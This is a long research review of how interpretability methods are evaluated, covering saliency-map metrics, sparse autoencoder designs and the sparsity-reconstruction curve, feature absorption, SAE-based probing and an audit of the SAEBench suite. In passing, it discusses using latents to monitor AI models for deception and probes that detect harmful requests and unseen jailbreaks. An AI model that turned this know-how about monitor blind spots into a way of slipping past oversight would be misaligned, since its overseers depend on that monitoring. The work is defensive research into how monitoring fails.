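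| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score surviving without those channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 38% |
| Direct optimisation | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% |
| Direct optimisation with a constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% |

Direct optimisation won easily on insertion, but its maps were scattered fragments, and most of its score did not depend on the channels that produced the original answer. The optimiser had learned to trigger the network's answer instead of finding the evidence for it. When Zhang and McMillan gave it an all-black image and a target class, it created a pattern that made the network output that class in 92.8 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the image network.

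The version in the last row of the table blocks changes that push the network's activations away from their values on the intact photograph. It still beat Grad-CAM on insertion, and the black-image trick worked only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Zhang and McMillan caution that more natural replacement values might have limited the original exploit, and that their channel test depends on its own design choices.

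Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, defend training on the insertion and deletion curves. They argue that if researchers accept these metrics as measures of a good map, optimising them is the principled thing to do. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the maps, using three kinds of pixel replacement and a random number of visible pixels. Its insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and it took about 0.004 seconds per map instead of 12.8. It ranked first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16.

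Møller and colleagues also report that Ra-NEM's maps change when the weights are random and stay steady when the image changes slightly. These results support the method, but neither check would detect a map that triggers the right answer in an unusual way. Ra-NEM may be less prone to this than Zhang and McMillan's optimiser, because it predicts each map in one pass and cannot keep adjusting it to a particular image. The black-image test would be a good way to check whether it is.

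### Whether a high score helps anyone

Deletion, insertion and ROAR do not measure whether a map is useful to the person reading it. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately left human judgment out of their metrics so that a correct map would not be penalized for defying human expectations. Hooker and colleagues note that people often prefer averaged maps because they look less noisy, but SmoothGrad, the standard averaging method, did no better on ROAR than choosing pixels at random.

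According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), existing metrics also neglect more specific questions that users may have, such as why a network chose one class over a particular alternative. A doctor who wants to know why a scan suggests a tumour and not a cyst gets little help from a map of everything that raised the tumour score. Testing whether maps help users would require a different experiment, in which some people work with the map, others work without it, and the researcher counts how many of the network's mistakes each group catches.

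Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation's intended use should decide which metric is used to evaluate it. They prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One metric measures whether the highlighted evidence is enough for the prediction by itself, and another measures whether the prediction suffers without it. Both are reasonable, but they can give different results. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for the prediction, so removing one changes little.

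When US lenders refuse credit, they must send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that one bank proposed for choosing those reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open, so even a specific use for an explanation does not always settle which metric is right.

### Poor validity, and what extra metrics did about it

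The main problem in this history is the validity of the metrics. Score gains from adaptive overfitting would disappear on new images, but there is no reason to expect the gains here to disappear. Blurring would probably improve ROAR results on new photographs too, and Zhang and McMillan's optimiser can find a high-scoring mask for any image.

The evidence for lock-in is weaker. Eight years after RISE, researchers still compare methods on the deletion and insertion metrics, and some now build methods around them. But other researchers kept proposing rival metrics and criticizing the established ones, so no single metric dominated the field as BLEU dominated machine translation.

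Having more metrics sometimes helped. Checking deletion as well as insertion, for example, would have revealed a problem with Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained optimiser. But many of the metrics blank out pixels, so they share a weakness, and a longer list gives researchers more chances to find a metric on which their method wins.

The most informative checks used cases where researchers could recognize a bad explanation without knowing the correct map. A black image contains no evidence of a goldfish, and an edge detector uses no information about the network, so neither should lead to a high score. But when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector scored highest.

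## Sparse autoencoders: designs chosen by one trade-off curve

Saliency researchers never settled on one metric, but researchers building sparse autoencoders for language models nearly did for about a year. During 2024 they published a series of new designs and compared them mainly on one graph, which plots how well an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations against how few latents it uses. The graph clearly influenced the designs, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to sparse autoencoders' later poor results on practical tasks.

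### How a sparse autoencoder works

In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, each activation x is a vector of n = 768 numbers. Language models seem to store far more than n concepts in such a vector, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This can work as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It has M latents, where M is much larger than n, and it works in two steps:

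- Encode: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
- Decode: x̂ = Df + b

The autoencoder learns the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f is a list of M strengths, most of them zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. Decoding multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds the results.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

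The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the strengths, called the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct x almost perfectly from large combinations of latents that mean nothing individually. The columns of D must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, without changing the reconstruction.

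### L0, loss recovered and the curve

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The L1 penalty is a substitute for L0, which ordinary training cannot minimise directly because a count changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow.

To measure reconstruction, researchers often run the language model with x̂ in place of x and see how much worse it predicts the next word. The model's loss is lower when it predicts better. The score called loss recovered compares the damage with what happens when zeros replace the activation:

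loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2, and the loss with zeros is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/10, or 98 per cent.

Scores on this measure overstate the quality of a reconstruction, because replacing activations with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It scored 98.2 per cent, but with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power.

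Raising λ lowers L0 and makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore train each design several times with different values of λ and plot the results as a curve. A new design is considered better if it reconstructs more accurately than the old one at every level of sparsity.

### From Gated to BatchTopK

The L1 penalty makes latents too weak, a fault called shrinkage. For an autoencoder with one latent whose correct strength is 1 and a penalty weight λ of 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's strength. This is lowest at f = 1/2, so the latent settles at half its correct strength. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed this by splitting the encoder in two. The penalty applies only to the gate, the part that determines whether a latent is active, while the other part sets the latent's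 strength.

The paper opens with the trade-off curve. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the original design for a similar reconstruction, even though the original was given 50 per cent more latents because it takes less compute to train. Correcting shrinkage in the original design closed only a small part of the gap, so the gated version had apparently also learned better directions. Raters who did not know which design each latent came from slightly preferred the gated latents, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

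TopK, which Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, drops the penalty, so nothing pushes the strengths down. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher choose L0 directly. TopK beat the original design on the trade-off curve and roughly matched Gated.

Gao and colleagues also wrote that improving the curve was not the end goal, and they tested their autoencoders in other ways. They checked whether single latents matched known concepts in 61 labelled datasets, whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent was active, and whether switching off a latent affected only a few of the model's possible next words. A higher k generally made latents harder to explain with text patterns but improved results on the other two tests, though most of these benefits disappeared when k became very large.

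*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold. Suppose the encoder computes 1.0 for a latent when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.3 through as a false alarm. Subtracting 0.3 from every value removes the false alarm but weakens the real signal to 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 1.0 unchanged. The threshold also allows training on L0, the number of active latents, directly. This number jumps for a single input as the threshold moves, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly. Training estimates the rate of that change from inputs for which the encoder's values are close to the threshold.

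JumpReLU's curve was as good as TopK's or slightly better, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the design a "mild improvement". Five raters found its latents about as interpretable as those of Gated and TopK. The researchers also wrote that nobody knew how well such ratings predicted whether an autoencoder would be useful.

TopK uses k latents on every input, however simple the input is. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n inputs. Some inputs then used a single latent and others more than 80. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both language models they tested. It also beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, but on the larger Gemma 2 2B its reconstructions usually damaged the model's predictions more than JumpReLU's did. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they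 expected it to be similar to TopK's because the designs are similar.

| Design | Opening figure of its paper | Evidence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | trade-off curve | blinded human ratings, inconclusive |
| TopK | reconstruction error against computing power and number of latents | several automatic measures |
| JumpReLU | sketch of why a threshold helps | human and automatic ratings, similar to rivals |
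| BatchTopK | reconstruction error and damage to predictions, compared at equal sparsity | none |

In the TopK and JumpReLU papers, the trade-off curve is in the next figure. All four abstracts also include claims of better reconstruction at a given sparsity. The order of figures shows what researchers thought would persuade readers, which is not quite the same as what they were trying to build. But *Jumping Ahead* describes a strand of research devoted to designs that "push out the Pareto frontier", the set of best available combinations of sparsity and reconstruction. Most of the faults that the four designs fixed, including shrinkage, were faults because they made reconstruction worse.

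The curve also influenced which designs others adopted. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large public collection of autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, used a TopK design partly because of TopK's results on "canonical metrics such as the sparsity-fidelity trade-off".

### Perfect scores without an explanation

Gao and colleagues point out that the curve stops being a useful measure at its extreme. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, which is the best possible score. But it would explain nothing, because a list of every activation the model can produce is no easier to understand than the model.

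Real autoencoders have a milder version of this problem. L0 is an average, so one latent active on half of all words counts the same as 50 latents each active on 1 per cent. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders both contain a few latents that are active on more than a tenth of words, and these tend to be hard to interpret. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had helped design JumpReLU, added a penalty that removed most of these latents. They reported in a post of research notes that reconstruction became slightly worse at a given L0, while interpretability stayed the same or improved when measured with more weight on frequently active latents.

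So the version with the less interpretable latents scored better on the curve. That ranking may not be wrong, however. A reader objected that a frequently active latent might represent something real that the model uses all the time, in which case breaking it up would make the explanation less accurate. The team agreed this was plausible.

### Feature absorption

A more serious fault appears when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, so a researcher who looked at examples would probably label it "starts with S". But it isn't active on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

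Latent 1085 now supplies the information that "short" starts with S, in place of latent 6510. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly on this word, so its contribution is similar. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they first removed only the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

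Training produces this arrangement because it is sparser. Suppose a quarter of inputs start with S, and a fifth of those are the word "short". There are two ways to reconstruct them perfectly:

- Separate latents: "starts with S" is active on 25 per cent of inputs and "short" on 5 per cent. Together they add 0.30 to L0.
- Absorption: the "short" latent also carries the S direction, so "starts with S" can stay silent on "short". It is then active on 20 per cent of inputs, and the two latents add 0.25.

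Absorption also lowers the L1 penalty. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 each, separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on the word "short". One latent pointing halfway between the directions needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption instead frees one of the k places for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

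Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these proportions, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the concepts occurred independently, it recovered all of them correctly. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in wider or sparser ones. Their count probably misses many cases, because they counted absorption only when the main latent was completely inactive and a single other latent took its place.

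Absorption matters most to someone who wants to use a latent for monitoring. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception because more specific latents had absorbed them, and looking at the examples that activate it would not reveal the gap. Yet absorption improves the trade-off curve, because it leaves fewer latents active. This is a problem of validity, and measuring the curve on new text would not expose it, since absorption has the same effect there.

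### Probes built from latents

*EIS XIII*, a critique written around May 2024, had already criticised Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders for not showing that they were more useful in practice than simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether they improved probing, which means training a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. They used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, but their probes used only the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between the two answers. They hoped that using a few meaningful latents would help when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

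To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then picked again with latent-based probes added to the list. With plentiful data, they picked a latent-based probe on 14 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them did not meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce or unbalanced. For mislabelled and shifted data, they compared the latent-based probe directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, and found no advantage.

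In one failure, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.64 on French translations of those sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Some early successes also disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues strengthened the baselines. Latent-based probes that used every word of a text, not just the last, beat ordinary last-word probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets. When the ordinary probes also used every word, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Latents did help reveal errors in CoLA, the grammar task from GLUE, by responding to ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as correct. Logistic regression could find such sentences too, but a single latent classified the mislabelled examples considerably better.

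The most direct evidence on the trade-off curve comes from a comparison of eight designs, from the original ReLU autoencoder of 2023 to the Matryoshka design of December 2024. Newer designs produced slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant and was small compared with the variation between designs. A year of progress on the curve had therefore brought at most a small gain in probing. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Sparser autoencoders also made worse probes, even though greater sparsity counts as an improvement on the curve.

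Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is also a proxy. A reader of the takeaways post argued that even an ideal autoencoder, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might do worse in this comparison. If so, a better design would not necessarily produce better probes, and the flat trend would be weak evidence about whether the curve was measuring progress.

### Google DeepMind lowers its priority

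In its first progress update, in 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In 2025 the team announced that it was giving that basic research lower priority.

With the announcement, Smith and colleagues reported another probing experiment. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on these. Probes based on a single latent did much worse. A probe using about 20 latents could fit the training data, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

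Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower for new ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost information the task needed. This part of the disappointing result suggests that reconstruction was still not good enough, and it can't be blamed on too much attention to reconstruction. An average error can also hide which information is missing.

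The team advised researchers to do much less "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and to study the limitations of autoencoders instead. It praised Matryoshka autoencoders, which involve a fairly small change to the training loss and seemed to reduce absorption considerably. That is some evidence that designers could have made progress on absorption earlier if they had tried.

The people giving this advice had helped make the curve important. Neel Nanda, who led the team, co-wrote the Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers and both sets of negative results. His involvement makes the criticism more credible, since it counts against his own earlier work, but it also means the two probing studies are not fully independent.

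Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In that case, the probing experiments show a limit of classifying with a few understandable concepts, whatever method finds them. Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. They thought "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, and they were no longer sure that even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe.

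Nanda replied that the decision was based on more than this experiment. Other practical tests had failed, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. Autoencoders also had known faults, such as absorption and missing concepts. Of these reasons, absorption has the clearest connection to the curve, because optimizing for sparsity directly encourages it. The failures on practical tasks could have happened under any metric if sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for those tasks. Testing whether the curve or the tool caused the failures would require comparing designs developed for the curve with designs developed for something else, on tasks where a good autoencoder should outperform other methods.

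### After the change of priorities

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved further from its original aims. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift from trying to understand models completely to work that researchers can check on today's models, using proxy tasks connected to specific safety goals. These tasks are still proxies, but a method can fail them in ways the trade-off curve would not reveal.

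The designs remain in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which studies how language models reason, uses TopK autoencoders to avoid shrinkage. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes autoencoders that follow concepts over longer stretches of text, uses BatchTopK for every autoencoder it trains. Both designs also let researchers set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the right penalty, which is useful whether or not the trade-off curve measures anything valuable.

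## SAEBench: a broader suite and the audit that found faults in it

By early 2025 some of the researchers who had built sparse autoencoders wanted a broader test than the curve of reconstruction against sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics. The autoencoders covered seven designs, including the original ReLU version, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, with dictionaries ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Most of the published comparisons use Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers chose not to combine the metrics into one score, because users have different needs and any weighting would be arbitrary.

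### What the metrics measure

SAEBench has eight metrics. One is loss recovered, the reconstruction score kept from the old curve. Another measures absorption, in which a specific latent fires instead of a general one on some inputs where the general one should fire. A third, unlearning, measures whether suppressing certain latents makes the model worse at answering questions about dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge.

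*Sparse probing* checks whether an autoencoder has a latent for a given concept, such as French text. The researcher finds the latent whose average activity differs most between French and other texts, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets on which Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders.

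In *automated interpretability scoring*, a language model judge reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it, such as "words for measurements". The judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 more texts activate the latent. Four of them do, and the other ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14 texts, or 71 per cent, so a score of 80 per cent is only about nine percentage points better.

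*RAVEL* tests whether editing latents can change one fact without disturbing others. The researcher encodes the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies selected latent strengths from Tokyo to Paris, and lets the model continue the text. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the local language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the rest.

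*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researcher trains it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender as well as profession. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (unbiased accuracy − accuracy before)

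Here the unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained on profession alone. If switching off the latents raises accuracy from 65 to 80 per cent, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95 per cent, SCR is (80 − 65)/(95 − 65), or 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The researcher switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier, measures how much accuracy it loses, and subtracts the average loss among the others. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the result is 0.18.

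For SCR and TPP, the researcher chooses how many latents to switch off. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 ("top-20") for their main results. They found that the designs compared in much the same way for any number from 5 to 50, but these patterns did not hold at 500.

### Why Matryoshka autoencoders looked better

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, put their latents in a fixed order. A small group at the front must reconstruct the activation without help, then a larger group that includes it must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. With three groups, training minimises

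‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖²,

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest group and x̂₃ the one from all the latents. The smallest group has to reconstruct every input with few latents, so it tends to learn common, general concepts.

This penalises absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. If the first latent does not fire on the word "short", the smallest group's reconstruction lacks the S direction and its error rises. However, the front latents can no longer specialise purely for the full dictionary, so the final reconstruction gets slightly worse.

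Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs on the old curve when fewer than 100 latents were active. But it led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported that it led by 30 to 40 per cent on absorption and SCR. Most designs did worse on these two metrics with larger dictionaries, but Matryoshka's absorption got only slightly worse and its SCR score generally improved.

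The lead was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents and often disappeared above that range. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, Matryoshka had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the metric to work.

If the new metrics are sound, this is good evidence of lock-in. A designer who judged ideas by the trade-off curve would have rejected Matryoshka and kept refining BatchTopK.

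### Rescoring the same autoencoder

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench, which he had co-written and whose absorption metric he had helped implement. He had also co-written the synthetic test used in part of the audit. The audit covers sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It leaves out absorption because that metric diagnoses one fault instead of measuring overall quality.

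Chanin first scored one autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as which examples the test uses. Any difference between the scores is therefore noise from the metric. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score.

| Metric | Average score | Variation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
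| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column assumes that two autoencoders are scored once each. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so he multiplied this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of about 3.93s. On TPP top-50, one autoencoder would have to score nearly twice as high as the other for the difference to exceed the threshold.

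### Synthetic data with known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used synthetic activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), for which the true features are known. The program that generates them has 16,384 "features", each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. It produces each activation by adding up a few features, each with its own strength. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only when its parent is, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

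Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on this data. He measured their true quality by pairing latents with features one to one and calculating how closely the directions in each pair matched. He then used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check how closely each metric's ranking of the autoencoders matched their ranking by true quality.

Sparse probing did fairly well on tasks of predicting whether a single feature was active, where its scores had a correlation with true quality of between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many latents the classifier used. However, with 16 latents nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, so the scores could not be used to distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones.

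SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting of top-10, but −0.64 at top-500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin also scored a perfect autoencoder, built from the first 4,096 true features and their exact strengths. Even at top-10, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs very few latents for the unwanted attribute, so switching off ten also removes information the classifier needs.

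TPP's ranking had almost no correlation with true quality at top-10 (−0.03), but the correlation reached 0.60 at top-500. Chanin could not test RAVEL or automated interpretability this way because they need a real language model or real text.

### Scores during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and scored them repeatedly during training. Sparse probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability scores rose. TPP fell for all four autoencoders whenever he switched off 50 or more latents, and SCR did the same at top-500. SCR at top-10 also fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. TPP at top-10 rose, as it should, but at that setting it had shown no relation to true quality on the synthetic data.

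Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a sign of a bad metric. This assumes that training makes an autoencoder better at separating concepts, which is not certain. Training for sparsity also encourages absorption, so some of the decline could be real. The synthetic results do not depend on this assumption and are stronger evidence against both metrics.

Most designers need to compare autoencoders that are nearly alike. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in a single setting, three times each, and examined 34 measures from SAEBench. For each one, he calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the choice of variant and how much from chance in training or fluctuation between checkpoints. Only seven carried a clear signal:

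- three measures of reconstruction
- the share of latents that are ever active
- sae-probes with one latent and with five
- RAVEL's combined score

"Clear" here means that the choice of variant explained more than a fifth of the variation, which happened in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations of pure noise. The shares are imprecise because each variant had only three training runs. The reconstruction measures were also among the most consistent, ranking the four variants in the same order in all three sets of runs.

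Designers can therefore tell most clearly whether a small change has helped by using the measures SAEBench was meant to supplement. Even researchers who accept the old curve's faults might keep using it for this reason.

### What remains of the Matryoshka result

Matryoshka led on five metrics, but Chanin advises researchers to avoid two of them, SCR and TPP. It still leads on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Matryoshka should reduce absorption, and the audit did not test that metric but gives no reason to doubt it. RAVEL scores were repeatable and rose during training. The lead on sparse probing is weaker evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on it fell within a narrow range, and gaps below 0.035 between single runs may be chance.

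The SCR result may also still have some value. The worst figures in the audit come from top-500, where Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that their patterns broke down. At top-20, which they used for their main results, SCR still correlated positively with true quality on a smaller set of synthetic autoencoders. A lead of 30 to 40 per cent is also too large to come from rescoring noise. But when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features were active, the correlation at top-10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough, because he had only five trained autoencoders for each version. They still suggest that SCR's reliability depends on properties of real models that nobody can observe.

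The original study of the synthetic data separately supports Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it matched the true features best, despite its poor reconstruction. They also tested Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time. It reconstructed activations well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

However, two-thirds of the features in that data belong to hierarchies, which suit Matryoshka. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated synthetic data in which every feature was independent. When some features were much more common than others, four designs all reached a reconstruction score of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Matryoshka's advantage therefore seems to depend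 on how far a model's concepts are nested, and the absorption found in real language models suggests that some of them are.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but reconstruct somewhat less well. They may also separate concepts better in other ways, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are the best design. Google DeepMind still used them in Gemma Scope 2, a collection from 2025, which shows that a design with a worse trade-off curve can be adopted. DeepMind's interpretability team had its own reasons to want less absorption, so SAEBench may not have been decisive.

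### Interpretability scores for networks that learned nothing

Researchers had tested saliency maps by randomising a network's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Most of their scores came from fuzzing, in which a judge sees marked words in a text and decides whether the marks fit the description of a latent.

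In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the method does detect a consistent link between latents and text.

A random network can have such a link because it still turns different words into different activations. A latent that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe correctly, but the description reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents at every depth of random networks usually responded to only one or a few words. In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

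Autoencoders may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and other metrics can show the difference. Karvonen and colleagues compared trained and random versions of Pythia-1B and found only a small gap in automated interpretability, but large gaps in sparse probing and SCR. The random network scored higher on TPP, although Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP was not designed for comparing different models.

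### How scoring choices affect the result

Automated scores also depend on how a researcher runs the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices separately: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. They used four scoring methods on two language models and also compared three autoencoder designs.

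Together, the four choices produced more variation than the design did, for every scoring method and both models. In one case the random draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent. The design's largest share was 11 per cent, for a scoring method called detection on the larger model, where the body of text accounted for 50 per cent.

Scores for individual latents were especially unstable. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" latents by score is therefore choosing partly at random.

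Average scores were more stable. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four bodies of text, and Chanin found that averages over 1,000 latents varied by 0.5 per cent when he changed the seed. But the comparison between designs can depend on the scoring method. Matryoshka and the original design differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one method and by 0.01 on fuzzing.

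van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they made, which weakens the main results of Heap and colleagues. However, Heap and colleagues also saw similar scores for trained and random networks with detection, the most stable of the four methods. The study by van der Ben and colleagues has limits too. It used one judge, one layer of each model and at most 267 latents per condition. They recommend that researchers repeat the scoring with several random draws before crediting a difference to the design.

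### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In a third, they trained the directions but kept each one close to its random starting point.

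They report that such baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But the results vary by baseline.

| Version | Reconstruction (JumpReLU) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
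| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that comes closest is the least random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, with any given concept. Training can raise this to about 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A latent can therefore learn a good deal about a concept while still meeting the 0.8 requirement.

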